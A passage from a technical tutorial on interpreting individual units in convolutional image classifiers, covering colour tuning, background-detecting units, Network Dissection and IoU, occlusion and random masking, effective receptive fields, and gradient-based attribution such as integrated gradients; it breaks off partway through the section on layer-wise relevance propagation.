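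Top images also show only the colours that excite a unit, not those that suppress it. Physiologists call a cell *colour-opponent* if one colour raises its activity above a baseline and another lowers it below that baseline. A unit's top crops may be orange, for example, without showing that blue suppresses it. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, therefore measured units' responses to controlled stimuli in 2,490 networks. In networks with a very narrow second layer, almost every unit in that layer was colour-opponent, and almost none in the next layer were. Networks without the narrow layer did not show this pattern. Since architecture matters this much, the percentages for VGG-M may not hold even for other ImageNet classifiers.

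Units can also respond to colour in forms that averaging pixels would not reveal, such as a printed name. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested the convolutional version of CLIP with 495,000 pictures, each showing a colour name printed in a second colour on a background of a third. Some units responded only to a particular name, such as "green", whatever the colour of the letters. Others responded to one colour whether it appeared as the word, the lettering or the background. These were in earlier layers than the units previously known to respond to both words and pictures of the same thing.

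CLIP had somewhat fewer colour-selective units than object-recognition networks usually have, and the hues they responded to closely matched the hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965. Arias and colleagues attribute the match to initial training on ImageNet, but OpenAI trained CLIP from scratch on images and captions from the internet. A likelier explanation is that the crops used to measure the units' hues also came from ImageNet. If so, the correlation reflects the choice of dataset more than any property of CLIP.

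Recent work has moved from units to whole layers. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compares how well eleven image encoders, all transformers rather than convolutional networks, capture human-like gradations between colours. Nine of them do this less well in layers closer to the output. The exceptions are two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images and so presumably need to keep colour to the end. The decline resembles the one in VGG-M, although a layer as a whole can preserve a colour that no single unit represents.

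Mid-level units seldom respond to colour alone. Rafegas and Vanrell found in *Color Representation in CNNs* (2017) that deeper units combine colour with shapes, such as car wheels and faces, or with an object and its surroundings, such as a blue sky behind it.

### Grass, sky and water

Some units respond to the surroundings and seem to ignore the object. In the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, an automatic comparison with hand-labelled images matched seven units to grass and seven to sky. The overlap between the area where the best grass unit (347) was active and the area labelled as grass was 12% of the two areas combined. For the best sky unit (115), the overlap was 7%. With overlaps this small, "fine upright texture" and "smooth pale area" might describe the units just as well. Grass and sky are also more relevant to this network's task than to that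 of a network trained on ImageNet, because a lawn helps identify a scene as a garden.

Networks trained to name objects also have such units. In the fifth layer of VGG-S, *Peeking inside Convnets* found units for clouds, for a seaside coastline, and for forests and bushes behind the subject. Another unit responded to out-of-focus backgrounds, but this was clear only from its top photographs because its optimised image was hard to interpret. For the muzzle unit, by contrast, the optimised image was more informative than the top photographs.

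In the mixed4c atlas, the plants become steadily blurrier along one path through the plant region. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* suggests that the network could use this blur as a clue to scale, since the background foliage is blurrier in a close-up of a small insect than in a photograph of a monkey.

In the same atlas, a continuous stretch of ground begins below the animals' legs and feet, with floors and earth that have no animal on them. These count towards classes such as "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant". Sand and rock then give way to beaches and open water. The water counts towards "starfish" and "sea lion" although no animal is visible in it. There is no real distinction yet between lakes and the ocean, and areas that support "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" are mixed with areas that support "stingray".

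A network trained only to name the main object is likely to learn these backgrounds, because they help predict the label. In mixed4d, the windows that count towards "fireboat" count even more towards "streetcar". One easy way to tell the two apart is by what surrounds the windows, water for the fireboat and buildings for the streetcar. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the atlas for the class "red fox" contains pointed ears and white snouts, but also woods and snow, and the one for "ibex" contains rocky hillsides. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) reports that the same network recognises zebras mostly by their stripes, which it also uses for lionfish, but that in a photograph where the zebras are very small, the main concepts present are grass and sky.

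The atlas researchers also tested whether objects that often appear together could mislead the network. Woks in the training photographs tend to contain noodles, so they pasted noodles onto pictures of frying pans. They also pasted a baseball onto pictures of grey whales, because one detector seemed to respond to both a baseball's red stitching and a great white shark's teeth and pink mouth. The baseball changed the network's classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, the network switched to the intended class for about two in five images. The noodles worked less well than the baseball, perhaps because some frying pans in the training set also contained noodles.

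### What an object and its background leave open

*Feature Visualization* gives three more units in mixed4a for which the photographs and the optimised image suggest different things. Unit 453 might respond to clouds or to fluffiness in general, unit 492 to buildings or to the sky behind them, and unit 6 to baseballs or to stripes. The two readings of unit 453 describe the same pixels, since a cloud is fluffy, while those of unit 492 describe different parts of the picture.

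Buildings and sky appear together in photographs regardless of what the network has learned, because a photographer usually has to stand back to fit a whole building in the frame, and sky fills the space above the roof. Similarly, animals appear in their particular habitats, and pets appear in gardens and on sofas. ImageNet reinforces these pairings because it contains hundreds of photographs of each object, and nobody chose them to vary the background.

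However, the pairing is rarely equally strong in both directions, which can help to identify what a unit responds to. Suppose that 80% of photographs of buildings include sky, but only 20% of photographs with sky include a building, while the rest show aeroplanes, ships, birds and mountains. If a unit responded only to buildings, its top nine images would all include sky about 13% of the time (0.8 to the ninth power). If it responded only to sky, all nine would include a building about one time in two million. If all nine images showed both, that would therefore be strong evidence against a unit that responds only to sky, but weak evidence against one that responds only to buildings.

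That calculation treats the top images as a random sample of photographs containing whatever the unit detects, but they are the ones that activate it most strongly. The nine top images for a unit that detects clear sky above a straight edge might well all show buildings. When two things appear together in the top images, it still helps to ask which of them more often appears without the other in photographs generally. If a unit supposedly detects grass but all its top images contain dogs, we need to explain why none show grass with cows, golfers or picnics instead.

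An optimised image avoids these pairings. However, *Feature Visualization* explains that an image optimised with few constraints is less closely connected to how the network behaves on real photographs, and that the constraints that make it more realistic can bring the misleading correlations back. The article also shows photographs for unit 492, from its lowest activations to its highest. The middle of that range is the better place to look for a building without sky or sky without a building.

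## Finding the region that drives the unit

### Enlarging the activation map

When a unit responds to photographs of buildings under a clear sky, its activation map gives a first idea of whether it is responding to the building or the sky. The map needs no extra computation, because the network has already produced it. For a unit in mixed4c, a researcher enlarges the 14 × 14 map to the size of the photograph, so that each value covers a block 16 pixels wide. The researcher then smooths the steps between blocks and overlays the result on the photograph in colour. If the bright area lies above the roofline, the unit is probably responding to the sky.

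The smoothing makes these overlays look more precise than they are. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns that any gradual fading in them probably comes from the enlargement. Plain stretching can also misplace the colour slightly. It centres the first value on pixel 7.5 and the second on pixel 23.5. But if every layer adds a symmetrical border of zeros half a filter wide, the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* centres the receptive fields on pixels 0, 16, 32 and so on. The whole overlay is then about 8 pixels too far down and to the right, enough to move the colour from a small animal's eye to its cheek.

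The receptive field causes much more uncertainty. When a mixed4c unit peaks over a dog's ear, the cause may be up to 150 pixels away, although the centre of the field has the most influence. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) took a layer's activations at one position in an image and searched other images for the most similar activations. The matches resembled the original at the centres of their receptive fields, even though the fields covered large parts of the images. A peak is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for what drives the unit.

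Enlarging a low-resolution map to find the region can mislead badly, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They studied ProtoTree, a classifier that compares parts of a new image with stored "prototypes", each taken from part of a training image. Its standard display enlarges a 7 × 7 map of similarity scores. On photographs of birds, this display placed 35.4% of the prototypes almost entirely on the background. Tracing the score back through the network to the pixels placed only 0.5% there.

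To test which display was right, researchers deleted the pixels that each one marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, or about the area of one grid cell. Deleting the pixels marked by the enlarged map left the similarity score at 98% of its original value on average, so those pixels hardly mattered. Deleting the traced pixels lowered it to 77% on average. Anyone who trusted the enlarged map would have concluded that a third of the prototypes represented branches and sky. The errors should be smaller for mid-level units, which have smaller receptive fields. ProtoTree's map comes from the end of a ResNet-50, where the theoretical receptive field is 483 pixels wide.

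### Matching the region to labelled objects

Someone still has to look at each overlay and name what is under the bright area. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step by comparing the bright area with images in which people had labelled the objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. A 2020 version of the method works as follows:

1. Run a collection of images through the network and enlarge the unit's activation map for each.
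2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions, counting all the images together.
3. Mark the region of each image where the unit is above its threshold.
4. For each concept, such as "airplane" or "grass", measure how well the marked regions overlap with the pixels that carry that label.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the best overlap, provided that the overlap exceeds 0.04.

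The 2017 version kept only the top 0.5% of positions. It also anchored the enlargement at the centres of the receptive fields, which avoids the 8-pixel shift.

The measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, or IoU. If $U$ is the set of pixels that the unit marks and $C$ the set that carries the label,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|U \cap C|}{|U \cup C|}$$

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 600, and 320 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 600 − 320 = 1,280 pixels, so the IoU is 320/1,280, or 0.25. An overlap of just 62 pixels would pass the usual threshold of 0.04, since 62/1,538 is 0.0403. In that case, 94% of what the unit marks would lie outside the concept, and the unit would miss 90% of the concept.

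Two unrelated regions that each covered 1% of the pixels would score about 0.005, so the threshold of 0.04 is eight times the chance level, although picking the best of more than a thousand concepts makes a high score by chance more likely. A unit that marks few pixels also can't score high on a large concept. If sky fills 10% of all the pixels in a dataset, a unit that marks 1% of the pixels can score at most 0.10, even if every pixel it marks is sky. The 7% overlap of the best sky unit in the scene-trained AlexNet may therefore be quite good.

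Unlike some simpler scores, IoU penalizes labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that activates on all cats and dogs and on nothing else. Recall, the share of the unit's activations that the label covers, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", while IoU is perfect only for "pet".

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 distinct object classes, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several units often matched the same concept. Units in conv5_1, two layers earlier, matched the most parts of any layer, 25, but only 28 object classes.

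One conv5_3 unit, number 150, matched airplanes. The network had never had "airplane" as a label, but it had learned to recognise airfields, hangars and runways. The unit's IoU was only 9.0%, but when Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others, it was right 85.6% of the time, with airplanes and non-airplanes weighted equally. A unit can evidently detect whether an airplane is present without marking its outline well. The labels used to compute IoU were also imperfect, because in 2020 they came from another neural network, whose own average IoU on objects was 23.4%.

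The automatic names are less reliable for earlier layers. In the 2017 study, people looked at 15 images per unit, with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether a name fitted most of them. For units with a clear theme in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of those written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones. Part of the problem is that the method can only choose names from its list of concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that people called "horizontal lines" and the method labelled "crosswalk". If the list has no word for a muzzle, a muzzle unit will probably get the name "dog" or "head".

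*Network Dissection* also provides some evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' objection that random mixtures of units look as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures that preserved all the information in the layer. The layer then matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This suggests that naming units makes more sense than naming arbitrary directions, though it doesn't show that every unit is meaningful.

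The method can't separate things that share a region, such as a muzzle and the "dog" segment it lies inside. It can also miss the leash if a unit activates only when both a dog and a leash are present, because the unit may still be active only over the dog. To find out what the activation depends on, we have to change the image.

### Covering parts of the image

*Occlusion* does this in the simplest way possible. A researcher records the unit's activation for the original photograph, covers a small square with grey, runs the network again and records the new activation. Then the square moves a few pixels along, until it has covered every part of the image. The effect of covering region $p$ is

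$$\Delta(p) = a(x) - a(x_p)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation for the original image and $a(x_p)$ the activation for the covered one. Drawn over the photograph, these differences form a heatmap.

Take an invented photograph of a dog with a ball on a lawn, for which a unit's activation is 40:

| Covered part | Activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 10 | 30 |
| One ear | 36 | 4 |
| Ball | 39 | 1 |
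| Patch of grass | 42 | −2 |

The muzzle accounts for most of the activation and the ball for hardly any. The negative value for the grass could mean that grass slightly suppresses the unit or that the grey square itself slightly excites it. A change of 2 is too small to tell which.

As in ranking images, the activation map has to be reduced to one number. Zeiler and Fergus summed the whole map for each position of their grey square. If the number is instead the map's maximum and the photograph contains two dogs, covering one muzzle moves the maximum to the other, and the number barely changes. Recording the value at the original peak position avoids this but ignores the second dog.

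Zeiler and Fergus used these drops in activity partly to check that their reconstructions showed the right part of the image. In a photograph of a car, as in the one of the Pomeranian with its ball, a unit and the classifier depended on different things. The most active unit in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A heatmap for the class "car" would therefore have been a poor way to find what that unit responded to.

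The size of the square affects the result. A square that covers both the muzzle and the ball can't separate their effects, and one much smaller than the muzzle may leave enough of it visible for the unit to respond almost as before. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and found 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That comparison used a class score and a single picture, so for a mid-level unit it makes sense to try at least two sizes and to be suspicious of anything that appears at only one.

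Occlusion is slow compared with an overlay. Sliding a 64-pixel square across a photograph 8 pixels at a time takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs of the network. However, each run gives the activations of every unit in every layer, so the same covered images can be used for every unit that has that photograph among its top images.

### Grey squares, black squares and blurs

Covering the muzzle also adds a flat grey square with sharp edges to the image. A unit that responds to boxes or straight edges may well respond to the square. No photograph in the training set had a grey square in the middle of a dog, so even a unit that doesn't normally respond to squares may behave oddly.

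*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that the mask's own effect on the network can ruin an explanation. One of the methods it tested blacks out patches of an image to varying degrees and learns which of them a prediction depends on. For a ResNet-50, the patches the method ranked highest were no better than randomly chosen ones. Such methods hide many patches at once, so a single square should distort the result less. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how to measure the problem by comparing how often the network predicts each class on clean images and on masked ones. If the masks push the predictions towards particular classes, the explanation mixes the effect of the mask itself with the effect of hiding what is under it. For a unit, a similar check is to put the square on images where it hides nothing relevant and see whether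 the activation changes.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests blurring the region or painting in something plausible, because solid colours produce textures that no tissue sample has. But Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred region from what remains, so a unit that responds to muzzles may still respond to a blurred one.

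Filling in plausible content can fail in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) replaces each 8-pixel-wide patch with several alternatives that a generative network produces from the surrounding area, and averages the results. The images look natural, but if the rest of a dog's face is visible, the network will usually fill the gap with another piece of dog's face. Only pixels that are both relevant and hard to predict from their surroundings then get a high score. For a unit that detects fur, this could completely hide the region that drives it, because a patch of fur surrounded by more fur is easy to predict.

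There is probably no neutral fill. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on a choice of what "absent" means, and that researchers should report the choice alongside the heatmap. An easy precaution is to repeat the test with grey, black and blurred squares. If covering the muzzle lowers the unit's activation by 30 points with one fill, 27 with another and 22 with the third, the fill doesn't explain the drop. Using only black squares remains common. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (November 2026) blacks out each cell of a grid in turn and highlights the one whose removal most reduces the score for a concept.

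### Measuring real receptive fields

Combining occlusion results from many photographs can also measure how much of the image a unit actually uses. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* did this in 2014 for two networks with the same AlexNet-like architecture, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to recognise objects. For each unit, the researchers selected the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each selected image, moving an 11-pixel-wide patch of random noise by 3 pixels from one copy to the next. The changes in the unit's activation at each patch position formed a *discrepancy map* for the image.

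A discrepancy map for one photograph reflects the particular dog in it. So they shifted each map to put the unit's peak position at the centre, and then averaged the maps. What remains after averaging is the area around the peak that the unit tends to depend on, whatever the picture. The average widths, in pixels, were:

| Layer | Theoretical | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
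| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the first layer, units use nearly their whole theoretical receptive field. By pool5 they use a bit over a third of its width, or about an eighth of its area. The results for the two networks are close even though they were trained on different tasks, which suggests that the architecture affects field size more than the task does. Individual units vary, though, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels in pool5. The small patch may also make the fields look smaller than they are, since covering 11 pixels of something large and repetitive, such as a lawn, may not change a unit's activation.

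Luo and colleagues later worked out why the gap widens with depth. In the simplest case, a stack of $n$ layers whose filters are all $k$ wide, with equal weights and a stride of 1, a pixel's influence follows a bell curve with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With 15 layers of width 3, the theoretical field is 31 pixels wide and $\sigma$ is 3.2. With 60 layers, the field is almost four times as wide, at 121 pixels, but $\sigma$ only doubles to 6.3, and so does the width of the area that most affects the unit. Real networks have unequal weights and larger strides, so the formula doesn't give their actual sizes, but the trend is the same.

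The 2014 study did not include InceptionV1. If mixed4c units used the same fraction of their receptive fields as pool5 units, the mixed4c units with the widest fields would depend on an area about 110 pixels across, or half the width of the photograph. The true figure may well be smaller because InceptionV1 has more layers. A crop of about 110 pixels around the peak should therefore usually keep the part of the image that drives the unit.

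These measurements can also improve the overlay. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) measured each pixel's influence on the last feature map of an ImageNet VGG-16 and found an almost perfect bell curve with a standard deviation of 32 pixels, although the theoretical receptive field is about 200 pixels wide. It then enlarged the map by spreading each value over a bell curve of that width, whereas ordinary enlargement only fills the gaps between neighbouring values. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) instead assigns each value to the receptive field calculated from the architecture. This includes every pixel that could matter, but for a mid-level unit it may cover the whole image. The bell curve is the better compromise, but it is an average over many images and can't show which pixels the unit used in a particular one.

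### Features that act together, and random masks

Covering one region at a time tests each region only while everything else is visible. If a unit responds to either of two features, covering just one may have no effect, so both will look irrelevant. The opposite error occurs when a unit needs both a dog and a leash. If its activation falls from 40 to 0 when either is covered, the drops add up to 80, twice the original activation. Adding up the drops for regions that don't overlap can help detect both errors. A total well below the original activation suggests that some features can substitute for others, and a total well above it suggests that the unit needs several at once.

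Covering two squares at a time would reveal such pairs, but the 441 positions from the earlier example form 97,020 pairs. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* used a faster method for scene labels. The researchers divided an image into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose absence reduced the correct label's score least, until the network gave the wrong answer. For bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. The same procedure would work for a unit, stopping, for example, when the activation has fallen by half. However, it finds only one sufficient set of regions, and there may be others.

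Petsiuk and colleagues hide many regions at once, at random. Their method, RISE, starts with a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is 1 or 0 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and trims it to fit. Multiplying the photograph by this mask leaves some parts visible and darkens others to black, without sharp edges. After thousands of masks, the score for a pixel is the average output over the masks that left it visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts it. RISE was designed for class probabilities, but a unit's activation $a$ can take their place:

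$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $M_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ masks, $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, which is 0.5 in this case.

Suppose the muzzle unit averages 18 over the masks that show the muzzle and 3 over those that hide it. The muzzle then scores 18. A patch of lawn that has no effect on the unit still scores 10.5, the average over all the masks, because the muzzle is visible in half of the masks that show the lawn. We should therefore compare each part of a RISE heatmap with that average, or subtract it before drawing the map.

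Each mask hides about half the picture, so across many masks each feature is tested both with its possible substitutes visible and with them hidden. This takes many runs of the network. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for each image with VGG-16 and 8,000 with ResNet-50. Even so, the random masks sometimes left noise in the background, especially when the objects in an image differed in size.

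"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compares RISE with a sliding square by deleting pixels in order of importance and averaging the probability of the predicted class as the image disappears. A lower average means the important pixels came earlier in the heatmap's ranking. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and the square scored 0.142. The square was 64 pixels wide, though, twice the width of a cell in RISE's grid, so some of the difference may come from patch size.

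Random masks also take the image further from a normal photograph than one grey square does. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier can label an oval piece of a picture on a plain background as a balloon. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes a correction for unnatural masked images, which improved RISE's deletion score by 14% for ResNet-50 and 7% for VGG-16.

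A mid-level unit should need fewer masks than a class score does, provided we record its value at one fixed position. If the unit's real receptive field is about 70 pixels wide, that value depends mainly on 9 to 16 of the 49 cells. But cells 32 pixels wide are too coarse to separate a dog's nose from the fur around it, and halving their width would put about four times as many cells inside the field.

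## Attributing the activation to pixels

RISE runs the network thousands of times to draw one heatmap. Gradient and relevance methods need between one and a few hundred runs, because they work backwards from the activation to the pixels. They use *backpropagation*, the calculation that training uses to find how a small change to any number inside the network would affect the output. As with RISE, we replace the class score with the unit's activation and ignore the layers above it.

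### Choosing the target

We first have to reduce the activation map to a single number, the target. The usual options are the value at one position, the highest value and the mean.

If the target is the value at one position, only pixels in that position's receptive field can receive credit. *Peeking inside Convnets* also used a single position for its optimised images, each of which shows what excites the unit at one point of the grid. The highest value has the same gradient as the position where it occurs, because a tiny change to the pixels rarely moves the highest value to another position. The gradient of the mean is the average of the gradients at all 196 positions. In a photograph of two dogs, a muzzle unit's map would therefore mark one muzzle if the target is the highest value and both if it is the mean. It makes sense to target whichever measure ranked the top images, since the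 map then explains why the photograph was chosen.

If a method also runs the network on altered copies of the image, fixing the position is safest, as it is with occlusion. If the unit's value at that position is zero, its gradient with respect to every pixel is also zero. To find what suppresses the unit there, we have to start from its value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero.

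### Gradients and guided backpropagation

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself,

$$g_i = \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the rate at which the activation $a$ changes as pixel value $x_i$ changes. One backward pass gives all 150,528 of these rates for a 224-pixel colour image. If a unit computes $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, whatever the image shows. It measures sensitivity and not contribution: if the first pixel is black, with a value of 0, it contributes nothing, but its gradient is still 3.

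On its way back to the pixels, the signal passes through many ReLUs, the steps that replace negative values with zero. Three well-known methods differ only in what they do there, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) explain in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*:

| Method | Blocks the signal if | ReLU input 5, signal −2 | ReLU input −5, signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
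| Plain gradient | the ReLU's input was negative | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | the signal is negative | 0 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | either is negative | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to produce their reconstructions. Guided backpropagation produces the cleanest pictures of the three methods, but its values no longer measure how much the activation would change if a pixel changed. Both methods discard negative signals, so they can miss parts of the image that lower the activation. For example, if foliage suppresses a unit that responds to buildings, a tree beside a house may be blank in the picture.

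*Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. For the unit that computes $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, this gives exactly what each pixel adds. It would do the same for a whole network of ReLUs if the filters had no constants, but filters usually have them. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the activation is only 0.1, but gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the pixel and −10 to the constant. At $x = 9.9$ both attributions are zero, so two nearly identical photographs can have very different maps.

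### When either eye is enough

Suppose a unit needs to see at least one eye, and that a single pixel represents each eye. The pixel's value is 1 if the eye is visible and 0 if it is covered, and the unit computes

$$a = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Both eyes are visible, so the input is (1, 1) and the activation is 1. Covering either eye leaves the sum at 1, so the activation does not change. The gradient is zero for both pixels, because the sum is 2 and a small change to either pixel leaves it above 1. Gradient times input is therefore zero too. All three measures give each eye a score of zero, yet covering both eyes lowers the activation from 1 to 0.

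This problem is called *saturation*. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with one ReLU, in which $h = \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and $a = 1 - h$. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail on this network even when it isn't saturated. At (0.3, 0.3), the activation $a$ is 0.6, and a small increase in either pixel increases $a$ by the same amount, so the correct gradient is 1 for each. But the signal passed back to the ReLU is −1, because $a$ falls as $h$ rises, and both methods set negative signals to zero.

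*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured how common saturation is in an Inception network by dimming photographs to black and gradually restoring their brightness. For most images, the score of the winning class had levelled off by 20% of full brightness. The scores before conversion to probabilities levelled off as well, so the conversion was not the only cause. The same test works for a hidden unit. If its activation, recorded at ten levels of brightness, is flat near full brightness, the gradient at the original image is unreliable.

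### Integrated gradients

If the gradient is uninformative at the original image, we can measure it on the way there. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a *baseline* image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black one. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph $x$ and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

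$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial a\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the two eyes, the baseline is (0, 0) and the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The sum of the pixels is $2\alpha$, so each gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 and each pixel changes by 1, so each eye receives 0.5, and together they account for the whole activation.

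The contributions always add up to the change in activation, $a(x) - a(x')$. At each point on the path, pixel $i$ is changing at the rate $x_i - x'_i$ and the activation responds at the rate given by the gradient. The activation therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}$$

and adding this up from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*.

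In practice, a program samples the gradient at a limited number of points. With five points on the path for the two eyes (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), only the first two have a gradient of 1, so each eye receives 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 points the total is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. The check takes almost no computation, and a hidden unit's map should have to pass it too.

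*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains classifications through concepts, uses integrated gradients to trace a concept's activation back to the pixels, with a black baseline and 50 to 300 steps. This takes no more computation than occlusion, which slides a grey square across the image, but integrated gradients needs a new set of runs for each unit, while occlusion can reuse the same runs for all of them.

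*DeepLIFT*, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the image with a baseline but takes a single backward pass. At each ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. For the two eyes, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is one half, and each eye again receives 0.5. But DeepLIFT's attributions can depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different attributions. Integrated gradients gives such networks the same attributions because it uses only true gradients.

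Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that meets certain reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of requirements that only this method does meet. But even if a method is the only one that meets a set of requirements, it may not measure what we want to know.

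The unit that needs both a dog and a leash might compute $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where the evidence is $x_1 = 1$ for the dog and $x_2 = 3$ for the leash. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the entire activation to the dog and none to the leash, because the dog's value is the smaller one along the whole path. But covering the leash lowers the activation from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and note that an alternative from economics, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, would give each half. They call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective", but for describing a unit, a map that leaves out the leash is clearly worse. It is worth running both occlusion and integrated gradients, because occlusion finds features that a unit needs together and integrated gradients finds features that can substitute for each other.

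### The choice of baseline

A pixel that matches the baseline always receives zero attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. The choice of baseline therefore matters for a unit that responds to a dog's black nose. Suppose the unit computes $\max(0, 1 - x)$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel. If the pixel is black, the activation is 1. The pixel receives all of this activation with a white baseline but none with a black baseline, which activates the unit just as strongly.

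Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. For a class score, a black image usually qualifies. But a hidden unit may respond to darkness or smoothness, so we need to check its activation on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also mention random noise, although black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, such as the dataset average, a sample of training images or a blurred copy of the photograph.

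Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what we want to measure differences against. For the dog's nose, a blurred copy is a better baseline than black, since blurring removes the shape of the nose but leaves a dark patch. In some networks an input of all zeros is brownish grey rather than black, because the software first subtracts the average colour of the training images. Anyone who repeats an analysis therefore needs to know the baseline's actual colour, not just that it was "zero".

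Hussain and Uludag (2025) define a simplified version of integrated gradients for hidden units in *BOLDREAMS*. Their networks predict activity in the human visual cortex, measured by brain scans, from the activation maps of image classifiers and CLIP. To see which pixels drive an artificial neuron, or the predicted signal in a small block of brain tissue, they average its gradients along the path from a zero baseline to the image. They then average the three colour values at each pixel and smooth the result with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of two pixels. The maps they show are for whole brain areas, not single units. In these maps, a model built on AlexNet relied mainly on the centre of the image, while those built on VGG-11 and CLIP also used the background.

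Their formula leaves out the factor $x_i - x'_i$. The black nose can therefore receive credit even with a black baseline, but the values no longer have to add up to the change in activation. Averaging the colours can also make a relevant pixel look irrelevant, because the gradients cancel if red raises a unit's activation and green lowers it by the same amount. Since many units are colour-selective, it would be safer to draw the three colours separately, or at least to average the absolute values of their gradients. The smoothing removes speckle but is wide enough to blur details such as whiskers.

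### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, shares out the activation one layer at a time. It gives the unit a relevance equal to its activation and divides this among the unit's inputs in proportion to what each contributed. It then does the same for those inputs, and so on down to the pixels. If $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the unit's relevance, the input receives

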